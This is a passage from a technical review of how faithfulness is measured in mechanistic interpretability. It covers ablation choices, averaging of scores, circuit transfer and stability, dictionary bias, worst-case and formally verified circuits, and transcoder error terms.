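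Switching to resampling has a larger effect on a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The researchers who found the circuit had replaced the other connections with means. When Miller and colleagues instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%. Ablating the entire model with means gives roughly the 33% expected from guessing, while ablating it with resampled values gives 0%, because the replacements all point to a specific wrong sport.

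A score of 0% therefore means that the circuit couldn't outweigh the wrong information in the rest of the model, though it may still contain information about the right sport. Miller and colleagues also note that the original researchers wanted only to find where the model recalls the fact. Removing the circuit destroys performance under both kinds of ablation, which supports that more modest claim.

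### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so it is hard to tell which of these scores is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used models that the compiler Tracr builds directly from short programs. At each position, one of these models, X-Proportion, outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

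The model has two layers, but its first attention layer and second MLP do nothing. The first MLP processes the tokens, and a single attention head then does the averaging. The head also has a direct connection from the input, which it uses only to get each token's position so that it can tell earlier tokens from later ones. If it averaged over all five tokens at every position, it would output 0.4 each time.

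Whether the true circuit includes the direct connection depends on the replacement:

- With resampling, the value comes from another input. The tokens differ, but the third token is still in the third position, so the head receives the same position information as before. The output doesn't change, and the connection is unnecessary.
- With zeros, the position information disappears and the output is wrong. The connection is necessary.

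(Mean ablation could go either way. A mean computed separately at each position keeps the position information, and a mean pooled over all positions deletes it.)

This had already caused a misleading result. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence. They defined the correct circuits as the connections needed under zero ablation, but their search methods used resampling or an approximation to it. None of the methods fully recovered these circuits. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits as the connections needed under resampling, and made the two other methods work on connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

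Any benchmark that scores methods by their overlap with a published circuit can make a method look weak, as happened with this search, if the researchers who found the circuit used a different kind of ablation than the method does.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues asked whether ablation can also make someone choose the wrong circuit from several candidates of equal size. They gave each circuit S two numbers:

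F(S) = minus the average KL divergence from the full model, on 100 validation prompts

Q(S) = the share of answers that match the full model's, on 100 other prompts

They computed F with zeros, means and resampled values in turn, but always computed Q with resampled values. For the greater-than task, Q counts valid completions (any later year) instead of matching answers. Take two circuits of the same size, and call the one with the higher Q "better" and the other "worse". The pair is misranked if

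Q(better) > Q(worse) but F(worse) > F(better)

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made candidates by editing published circuits, replacing anywhere from one component to three quarters of them with components from outside the circuit. The table gives the share of candidate pairs that are misranked, including some results that use the logit difference instead of KL.

| Task | KL, resample | KL, mean | KL, zero | Logit difference, resample | Logit difference, zero |
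|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 2.9% | 78.7% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% | 6.3% | 16.8% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 3.2% | 20.2% |

On the greater-than task, using zeros instead of resampled values raises KL's misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. Random guessing would misrank about half the pairs, so KL under zeros is useless here for predicting which circuit has the higher Q. The measure matters as much as the ablation. The logit difference misranks only 24.6% of greater-than pairs under zeros, but it misranks 78.7% of pairs on IOI, where choosing the circuit with the lower score would be more accurate.

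In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times each per task and compared the circuits found by the same method with one another. With resampling throughout, KL misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP (which learns which edges to keep), 15.9% from EAP (a simpler version of EAP-IG), 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. They attribute the misrankings to "context distortion", in which replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it and affects some circuits more than others.

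Using Q as the standard limits the conclusions these results support, because Q is itself a faithfulness score. It measures only answer agreement (or valid completions), and only under resampling ablation.

When F also uses resampling, F and Q are both measured with the circuit in the same kind of altered context. The misranking rates of 13.2–24.4% must therefore come from the difference between KL and answer agreement, which can disagree on near-ties, or from chance differences between the two sets of prompts. Of 5,316 pairs, 959 were misranked, but only 36 by 5 points or more. The median loss in Q was 0.67 percentage points. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300.

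The losses under zeros are too large for this explanation. In the misranked greater-than pairs from the first experiment, the circuit with the better KL score gives valid completions 25.5 points less often on average. But F uses zeros here and Q uses resampling, so the result shows that the two kinds of ablation favour different circuits, not which kind is right. If Geng and colleagues had computed Q with zeros, the scores under resampling might have looked unreliable instead.

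### Restoring part of the original context

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misrankings from the second experiment that appeared on both sets of prompts and lowered Q by at least half a point. Half came from resampling, a quarter from means and a quarter from zeros. For each pair, they restored the full model's own activations on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether KL now ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 random selections per pair, ten at each of five sizes, and counted a success only if a selection that worked on the validation prompts also worked on the other set.

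They succeeded in 96 of 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the places where outside signals enter was enough, typically a single component's inputs with 17 connections. So the ranking of two circuits can depend on a small part of what surrounds them.

The result of 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence for context distortion than it seems. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and with so many attempts per pair, some would succeed by luck. At the largest size, ten attempts were enough in 92 cases. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of reversing the ranking for any reason, at least one of ten would succeed about 92% of the time. Checking on new prompts rules out a fluke of the validation prompts, but it doesn't show that the restored signals repaired a distortion. A restored activation also contains information about the prompt, possibly including the answer,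 and the ranking may reverse because one circuit uses that information better.

A useful control would run the same search on pairs that KL ranks correctly. If restoring a few signals also reversed most of those rankings, the experiment would show only that rankings between similar circuits are fragile.

Even so, the study shows that the circuit with the best KL score when the removed parts are set to zero is often not the one that best reproduces the model's answers when other prompts supply the missing values. Sometimes the gap is wide. When several searches return circuits within a point or two of each other, the one with the best KL score isn't reliably the best by answer agreement.

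### Different questions, or wrong answers?

There are two ways to understand why scores depend so much on the replacement. Miller and colleagues hold that the ablation partly determines the task, so different scores answer different questions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's behaviour depends on facts that all the test prompts share, as well as on facts that differ between them.
2. The replacement determines which shared facts the circuit gets for free. Means and resampled values from the same template supply them, and zeros do not.
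3. A circuit has to work out for itself whatever it doesn't get for free, so each replacement sets a different task.
4. Two scores for the same circuit can therefore differ without either being wrong.

In X-Proportion, the direct connection belongs in the circuit if working out the positions is part of the task, but not otherwise. Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IOI. Zeros are suitable if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name at all, and means over the templates are suitable for finding how the model gets the right name once it is going to output one.

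But this argument can't explain all the differences. Means and resampled values from the same three-name prompts supply the same shared facts, yet they gave the IOI circuit different scores. Resampling could be considered a harder test, since it checks whether the circuit still works when the rest of the model favors a different answer. It is much harder to argue that a mean over seven prompts tests something different from a mean over a hundred.

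The alternative is that some of the scores are contaminated by the replacement itself:

1. A test should measure how much the behaviour depends on information that the circuit lacks.
2. A replacement deletes that information but also inserts something, which can mislead later components or put them in states they never entered in training.
3. The damage from what it inserts varies with the replacement, even when the deleted information is the same.
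4. Of two replacements that delete the same information, the one that does more damage overstates what the circuit is missing.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the strongest case for this view. They call the damage from inserted information "spoofing" and try to minimise it by choosing the best constant to replace a component with. Let L(a) be the average loss, measured against the full model's predictions, when the constant a replaces the component on every prompt of the task. Optimal ablation uses the a with the lowest L(a). Zeros and means are also constants, so they can't give a lower loss. A value from a randomly chosen prompt can't give a lower loss on average either, because its expected loss is an average of L(a) over the possible values, which can't be below the minimum.

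None of these replacements depends on the current prompt, so each one deletes all of the component's information about it. Any damage beyond the minimum must therefore come from the values they insert. For the median head or MLP on IOI, the minimum was 11% of the damage from zeros, 33% of the damage from means and 18% of the damage from random resampling, so by this reckoning most of the damage that the usual methods measure comes from spoofing.

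The choice of replacement also affects verdicts on whole circuits. When Li and Janson replaced the removed parts with mean activations, randomly resampled activations or activations from matched altered prompts, they found circuits with fewer edges than the published IOI circuit and about 85% less loss, which suggests that the published circuit is poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has only 29% less loss than the published one.

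The first argument still applies to optimal ablation. Li and Janson fit the constants on prompts from the task, so the constants can supply facts that those prompts share, such as that a name comes next. Their method reduces spoofing for one particular question, but testing whether the circuit works out those facts itself would require a different method. The fitting also adds many free parameters. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, each with an output of 768 numbers, so there can be about 120,000 fitted numbers. These can't carry information specific to the current prompt, but they may put later layers into a state that helps the circuit and that the model never enters on its own.

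If contamination only ever lowered scores, a high score would be safe. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation partly by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for most circuits, but there are exceptions. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit with a control set of heads labelled "near-zero", presumably for their low estimated importance. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the control set had the highest faithfulness under zero ablation for several languages, although removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zero ablation removes heads that interfere with the task. Even if replacements always lowered scores, they could lower one circuit's score more than another's and reverse their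 ranking.

Some results hardly depend on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of identifying GPT-2 small's backup heads for IOI, scoring each from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time scores 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for other heads being ablated, scores between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, means, resampled values and random noise. Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find backups under any replacement, because a backup matters most when another head is gone. Some sensitivity to the replacement may therefore mean that the test doesn't suit the question.

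Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different comparisons. A difference in scores is an artefact when both replacements supply the same shared facts, as with means taken over small and large sets of prompts. If the replacements supply different facts and the circuit needs those facts, as in X-Proportion, the scores measure different things. Going from resampling to zeros changes both the facts supplied and the amount of spoofing, so either change could have caused the jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on greater-than.

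An experiment could distinguish these explanations by using constants fitted on general text instead of task prompts. Like zeros, these constants would withhold most of the task's shared facts, but with less spoofing. If they ranked the greater-than circuits in the same order as zeros, zero ablation and resampling would be measuring different things. If they gave the same order as resampling, the ranking under zeros would be an artefact.

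## Which inputs are tested and how they are averaged

Fitting replacement constants on general text instead of task prompts would change only the data, yet it could change which circuit comes out ahead. Data have four roles in a faithfulness test:

- Discovery data are the inputs researchers use to find a circuit or train a dictionary.
- Test data are the inputs on which they score it.
- Replacement data supply the values that stand in for the removed parts.
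- Target inputs are the ones the claim covers.

A claim's input distribution is the set of inputs the claim is about and how often each one occurs. A score estimates faithfulness on that distribution only if the test data are a fair sample of it.

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues took the discovery, test and replacement data from the same 15 templates. The claim that the circuit explains how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects extends to sentences that fit none of those templates. Ameisen and colleagues filtered the prompts they used to measure how often their largest CLT agrees with the original model, so their figure also covers only part of ordinary text.

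### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a test has just two prompts, with these logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.0 | 92% or 188% |

Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gives 3.0 / 3.25 = 92%. Averaging the two percentages gives 188%. The circuit passes an 80% threshold either way, but it looks like a close match at 92% and seems to overshoot badly at 188%.

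The two methods differ in how they weight the prompts. If the full model's logit difference on prompt i is mᵢ and the circuit's is cᵢ, then

(c₁ + c₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …) = w₁ · (c₁/m₁) + w₂ · (c₂/m₂) + …

where wᵢ is mᵢ divided by the sum of all the m's. The ratio of averages therefore gives most weight to prompts on which the model strongly prefers the right name. The average of ratios weights all prompts equally, so one prompt on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate it. If the model's difference on prompt 2 were 0.01, the circuit's share there would be 15,000%. If it were −0.5, the share would be −300%, even though the circuit picks the right name and the model doesn't.

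Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences of the circuit and the full model across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's logit difference on them was close to zero. The ratio of averages is the more sensible summary here because such prompts don't dominate it.

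Neither average shows how closely the circuit matches the model on individual prompts. If the model's logit difference is 4 on both of two prompts and the circuit's is 0 on one and 8 on the other, both methods give 100%, although the circuit is off by 4 logits each time. Miller and colleagues found similar variation in the IOI circuit, where even the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. This range is better evidence of variation than the extreme outliers are, because a few tiny denominators hardly affect it. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

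Some of the spread is systematic. The IOI circuit scores higher when the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when it comes second, so the average depends on how many sentences of each kind the test set contains. Results from Rai and colleagues suggest that this isn't specific to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They used EAP-IG to find circuits on seven versions of the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and six of the seven score higher when the repeated name comes first. The exception is the circuit they found on sentences where the repeated name comes second. The circuit they found on a mixture of both orders scores 0.76 when the repeated name comes first, 0.40 when it comes second and 0.73 on the mixture, so a reader who saw only the mixture score would not suspect the 0.40. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, all seven circuits score lower when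 the repeated name comes first.

### Other wordings of the same task

Rai and colleagues tested how well circuits found on one version of a task work on other versions. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying details such as the number of people in the sentence, the phrasing of a sum, or which of eight boxes the question is about. For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on 200 new prompts from that version and from related ones.

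They compare the transferred circuit with the circuit found on the version being tested. The transfer fails if the transferred circuit scores lower by more than a noise margin, which they estimate by repeatedly redrawing the 200 test prompts. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transfer in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. Here are some individual results:

| Model | Circuit found on | Tested on | Score | Score of the circuit found on the tested version |
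|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names | IOI with letters ("Person X") | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI with letters | IOI with names | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IOI with two people | IOI with three people | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IOI with three people | IOI with two people | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | first box | eighth box | 0.27 | 0.93 |
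| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | eighth box | first box | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | eighth box | third box | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | "the addition of 20 and 40" | "how much is 20 plus 40" | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The rows about boxes show how much a narrow test set can miss. A circuit found using only questions about the first of the eight boxes scores 0.80 on those questions but keeps about a quarter of the effect on questions about the last box. The circuit found on the last box scores at least 0.86 at every position.

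Some changes of wording don't matter, though. All the arithmetic circuits score at least 0.90 on every version of addition they were tested on, and circuits for a sequence-repetition task transfer in both directions between all nine pairs of versions.

The counts of successful and failed transfers also depend on a threshold. Rai and colleagues judge a transferred circuit against the circuit found on the inputs being tested, so it can fail with a high score or succeed with a low one. In the seven pairs where transfer fails in both directions, three of the 14 transferred circuits score above 0.9 and would pass the customary 80% threshold. One of these is the eighth-box circuit, which scores 0.96 on the third box but counts as a failure because the third box's own circuit scores 1.08. If the goal is a score close to 1, the transferred circuit is better. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary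 two-person IOI sentences in both name orders scores only 0.61 on sentences with an extra clause, but counts as a successful transfer because the circuit found on those sentences scores 0.56.

With a fixed threshold of 80%, only four of the seven pairs would still fail in both directions. Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different versions, so their evidence is weaker for the other three pairs.

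They also had to drop one pair, boxes named by colour in Qwen, because the fully ablated model scores almost the same as the full model, which makes the denominator of F nearly zero. One circuit scored 2.49 on this pair, and the noise margin was about 122 percentage points.

### Other samples of the same prompts

The noise margin accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the discovery prompts, which also affect the circuit. Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of the same version's prompts, and these circuits have an overlap (edges in both divided by edges in either) of 0.58. The median overlap between circuits from different versions is 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transfer in neither. Most of the difference in edges between two versions therefore also appears between two samples of prompts from one version.

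*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much a circuit changes when the prompts used to find it are resampled. The paper uses EAP-IG and related methods to find circuits for IOI, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. For each, the researchers made 100 new discovery sets by sampling prompts from the original set with replacement, then searched for a circuit on each set. The average overlap between the resulting circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

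New prompts from the same generator gave a higher average overlap, 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. This is odd because a new sample should differ from the old one at least as much as a reshuffled copy does. The averages may not be comparable, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, for instance, and the paraphrase average therefore covers fewer tasks. They tentatively propose a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable, and all three averages fall below it.

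The instability starts with single edges, whose importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured edges in GPT-2 small exactly, by replacing them one at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With the faster estimates from EAP, it often exceeded the mean. With 100 independent prompts, these figures imply standard errors of about 5% and 10% of the mean, which is precise enough to pick out the strongest edges but not to rank edges near the cut-off whose scores differ by a few per cent. Circuits can therefore overlap little and still share a stable core, because the overlap measure counts a marginal edge as much as a vital one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the core could be either stable or unstable.

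How the method combines an edge's effects across prompts can matter more than which prompts it uses. The lowest overlap reported for the greater-than task, 0.086, comes from the instruction-tuned Llama model. Two settings were changed at once for that result, but other results help separate their effects. The table gives the number of shared edges, calculated from the reported overlaps and circuit sizes. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

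| Effects combined by | Replacement values | Edges | Edges shared with the first circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | means | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| sum | another prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| median | another prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |

Changing only the replacement values shrinks the circuit from 28 edges to 16, all of which were in the larger circuit. The 10-edge circuit shares three edges with the 28-edge circuit, so it shares at most three with the 16-edge one. Switching from the sum to the median therefore replaced most of the circuit.

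Summing effects across prompts favours edges with large effects on some prompts, while taking the median favours edges that matter on a typical prompt. Suppose one edge has an effect of 10 on 40% of prompts and none on the rest, and another has an effect of 1 on every prompt. Over 100 prompts, the sums are 400 and 100, so the first edge ranks higher by sum. The medians are 0 and 1, so the second ranks higher by median. If the discovery data mix two mechanisms, as in Rai and colleagues' mixture of addition and entity binding, using the median can drop edges that the rarer mechanism depends on.

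Errors of 0.19 and 0.20 are too close for the test to show which of these nearly disjoint circuits is the better explanation. On the other two tasks, the circuits found in the same model disagree with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Those circuits would fail any reasonable threshold, so their instability is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that researchers would accept.

### Dictionaries and simplified models on unfamiliar text

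An SAE's discovery data are the text it was trained on, and rare features of that text contribute little to its training objective. Suppose an activation has a variance of 1,000, and a feature involved in refusing harmful requests adds a vector with a squared length of 100 whenever it is active. In web text, the feature is active on one token in 10,000. An SAE that misses only this feature leaves a variance of 0.01 unexplained, so its explained variance is 99.999%. In a set of refusals where the feature is active on half the tokens, the same SAE leaves 50 unexplained, or about 5% if the variance is similar. Learning the feature therefore barely improves the training objective on web text, and a test on web text would not reveal that the feature is missing. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs showed the same bias towards common features.

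An unfamiliar test set can also make a dictionary look better than it is. For example, a nearly inactive SAE from Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored 121%.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, demonstrate the problem using a simpler kind of compression. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Its second attention layer does this by comparing vectors called queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues found the main directions of these vectors on 1,000 training strings and discarded the other directions.

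With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model nearly matched the original's predictions on strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions fully account for the layer, and would have wrongly expected the original to make the simplified model's errors on new patterns.

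A simplification can also err in the other direction, making the original model look more reliable than it is. In a second simplification, the layer puts all its attention on the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it. This version matched the original on every test set except strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original is right only about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code, whose simplified versions were less faithful in other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, such as bracket matching.

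*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a likely explanation. Networks can represent an easy feature with much more variance than a hard one. In a small network that had learned one of each, keeping only the two directions of greatest variance preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept. If the test inputs require only the easy feature, two directions will appear to be enough.

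These experiments used a few fixed directions for all inputs. An SAE can use different features on different tokens, so it may lose less. But SAEs are usually trained to minimise squared error on a particular collection of text, so they have the same bias towards whatever is large and common in that text.

### Average and worst case

An explanation can fail on some of the inputs it is supposed to cover even when researchers test on the right distribution and average sensibly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. For each task, they paired every one of 1,000 test prompts with every one of 1,000 replacement prompts and measured KL divergence from the full model on all million pairs. In this "free" pairing, a sentence about a necklace in a restaurant can receive values from one about a drink in a garden.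 They also tried matched pairs, which for IOI have the same place and object and differ only in the names.

| Task | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
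| Python documentation | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

With matched pairs, the largest divergence for IOI is 15 times the mean. One of the worst cases is an ordinary sentence in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model correctly predicts Stephen, but the circuit confidently predicts Jacob.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that a circuit that fails on some of a task's inputs leaves part of the model unexplained, even if it does well on average. The IOI circuit does especially badly when the object is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, and they suspect that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences. Failures also matter more when an optimization process can exploit them. For example, if engineers use a circuit to edit a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, the training may push that other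 model towards outputs on which the edit fails. They describe this as speculation, but it is a good reason not to assume that rare failures are harmless.

One objection to judging a circuit by its worst input is that the largest error depends on how many inputs someone tests. For matched IOI pairs, KL is 3.85 at the 99.9th percentile, 5.34 at the 99.99th and 8.83 at the maximum, with no sign of levelling off, so a larger sample would probably contain a larger error.

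A circuit can also have a large KL and still give the right answer. In the ten worst free pairs for the greater-than task, the circuit's top answer is always the same as the model's. Most of these pair a prompt with a late year, such as 1694, where only a few completions are valid, with a replacement prompt that ends in 01, where nearly all are valid. The KL is large because the circuit gives too much probability to years that are too early.

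Some of these failures are due to the replacement data. Seven of the ten worst pairs for Python documentation use the same replacement prompt, which has a parameter called "file", and the circuit often outputs "file" even though the word isn't in the test prompt. Five of the ten worst free pairs for IOI also share one replacement sentence. A search for a circuit's worst inputs can therefore find the most disruptive replacements instead.

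Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing by arguing that Wang and colleagues never mention places or objects in their explanation of IOI, so changing them shouldn't matter. Free pairing is a fair test of the explanation as stated, but it raises the mean KL for IOI from 0.59 to 5.15, which means the circuit already fails on the average prompt. The matched results are better evidence that a circuit can do well on average but fail in the worst case.

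A high percentile avoids the first objection because it has a definite value for a given distribution, and sampling can bound it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples this takes. With 1,049 independent random inputs, the sixth-largest error is at or above the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. Their method needs about 31,000 inputs to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability. However many inputs are sampled, an untested input could still have a larger error.

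### Circuits with guarantees

A proof can rule out such errors. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit input-robust if

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a set Z

where Z contains every point within a small distance of some chosen inputs, and δ is the largest acceptable difference in output. To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and run a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. If the bound on the difference is at most δ, the circuit passes for all the infinitely many inputs in Z.

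Two methods searched for circuits in four small image classifiers by removing one component at a time as long as the circuit still passed. One tested each removal on sampled images, and the other required a proof.

| Data | Robust circuits, sampled search | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 50 min |
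| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

Most circuits that passed on the samples failed somewhere in the small neighbourhoods around those samples. The circuits with proofs were only 2% to 26% larger. This partly answers another objection to worst-case tests, that a circuit covering every exception would be too large to understand. But the proofs took thousands of times longer to find, and these networks are tiny compared with a language model.

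Hadad and colleagues apply the same idea to replacement values. They require the circuit to work with every set of values that the removed parts could take on inputs in a region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits they found using zeros or means as replacement values met this requirement, depending on the data.

Adding edges to a circuit can make it fail a threshold it used to pass, as happened with Elimadi's robust model at 95%. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a circuit has to pass both for all inputs in Z and for all replacement values from a region that includes Z. The proof also assumes that any mixture of values from different inputs in the region is itself an allowed replacement. Adding edges restores some true values, but the smaller circuit already had to pass with those values as replacements, so the larger circuit passes too.

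The guarantee covers only the set of inputs the researchers chose, which may not match the claim. A suitable set is also harder to choose for text than for images, because changing a single token can change the right answer, while a slightly altered image usually shows the same thing. For a narrow task, researchers could test every sentence instead. With 100 names, 15 templates and two name orders, IOI has 297,000 sentences before counting changes of place or object. GPT-2 is small enough to test on all of them when the replacement values are fixed means. With resampling, a complete test would have to combine each sentence with every possible replacement prompt.

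## Transcoders and attribution graphs: how the error term is counted

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, so researchers have to choose which inputs to average over only when they score many graphs together. For every graph, though, they have to decide how to treat the error term, which is the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They can leave it out, add it back as a fixed vector, or count how much of the output depends on it. The same transcoder can match half of a model's predictions without the error terms and all of them with the terms added back.

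### The replacement model

In the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues build from a CLT, three steps take the place of each MLP:

1. The CLT reads the residual stream and computes how active that layer's features are.
2. The model adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it, and puts the sum into the residual stream.
3. The next layer reads the result, including any errors.

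In formulas, the output that replaces the MLP at layer l is

ŷ_l = D(1→l)·a₁ + D(2→l)·a₂ + … + D(l→l)·a_l

where a_k lists the feature strengths at layer k, and the columns of D(k→l) are the vectors those features write to layer l.

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model has an average normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% when its inputs are the original model's activations. In the replacement model, an error at layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, so layer 4's features activate at the wrong strengths and add their own error. The CLT was also trained only on the original model's activations, not on these altered inputs.

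Suppose each layer adds an error of length 1, all errors point the same way, and each layer multiplies the errors it receives by g. After n layers, the total is 1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹. The 18-layer model has 17 layers with MLPs, so the total is about 8 if g is 0.9, 17 if g is 1, and 41 if g is 1.1. A replacement model with a modest error per layer can therefore be good or very bad.

The 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues found also depends on their choice of prompts. They kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out confident predictions almost certainly lowers the figure, because small errors rarely change a high-confidence prediction. Leaving out wrong predictions probably raises it. When the original model is right, the text usually contains good evidence for the answer, which the replacement model may also use, whereas a wrong prediction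 can depend on details that the replacement model loses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model is right and confident on 30% of tokens, where the replacement agrees with it 95% of the time. It is right but less confident on another 20%, with 50% agreement, and wrong on the remaining half. If agreement on that half is 40%, overall agreement is 58.5%. If it is 20%, overall agreement is 48.5%. The filtered figure of 50% could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary text.

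*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses prompts for its graphs in the same way, using four conditions. The model must predict the right token, with a loss above 0.2 nats (a confidence below 82%). The token must also be rare in general text and absent from the prompt so far. These last two conditions exclude words like "the" and simple copying, which are probably among the easiest predictions to preserve.

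### Adding the errors back

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is meant to stay as close as possible to the original. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapt the method to image generators and describe three substitutions:

- Normalisation steps, which rescale a vector before a layer reads it, keep the scaling they used on this prompt.
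- Attention heads keep the attention patterns from this prompt, which determine how much each token takes from each other token.
- Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus the error term recorded on this prompt.

None of these changes the output on that prompt. The error term is y − ŷ, where y is the MLP's original output and ŷ is the reconstruction, so adding it to ŷ gives y.

If a transcoder had no features, its reconstruction would be zero and the error term would be the MLP's entire output. The local replacement model would still match the original model's predictions exactly, so agreement between their outputs is no evidence that the features explain anything.

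The local replacement model can also stop matching the original model when an MLP's input changes. Suppose an MLP squares its input, x, and x is 3 on the prompt, so the output is 9. A transcoder has one feature that outputs 2x, or 6, leaving an error of 3. The local replacement model adds that error as a constant, so it computes 2x + 3, which is also 9 when x is 3. If x rises to 4, the MLP outputs 16 but the local replacement model outputs 11, because the feature's output rises by only 2 and the error stays fixed.

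Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so researchers can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that this division is exact only while both are frozen. If a feature affects the output by changing where a head attends, the graph leaves that effect out.

### Completeness and replacement scores

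The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output. An edge records how much one node directly contributes to another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

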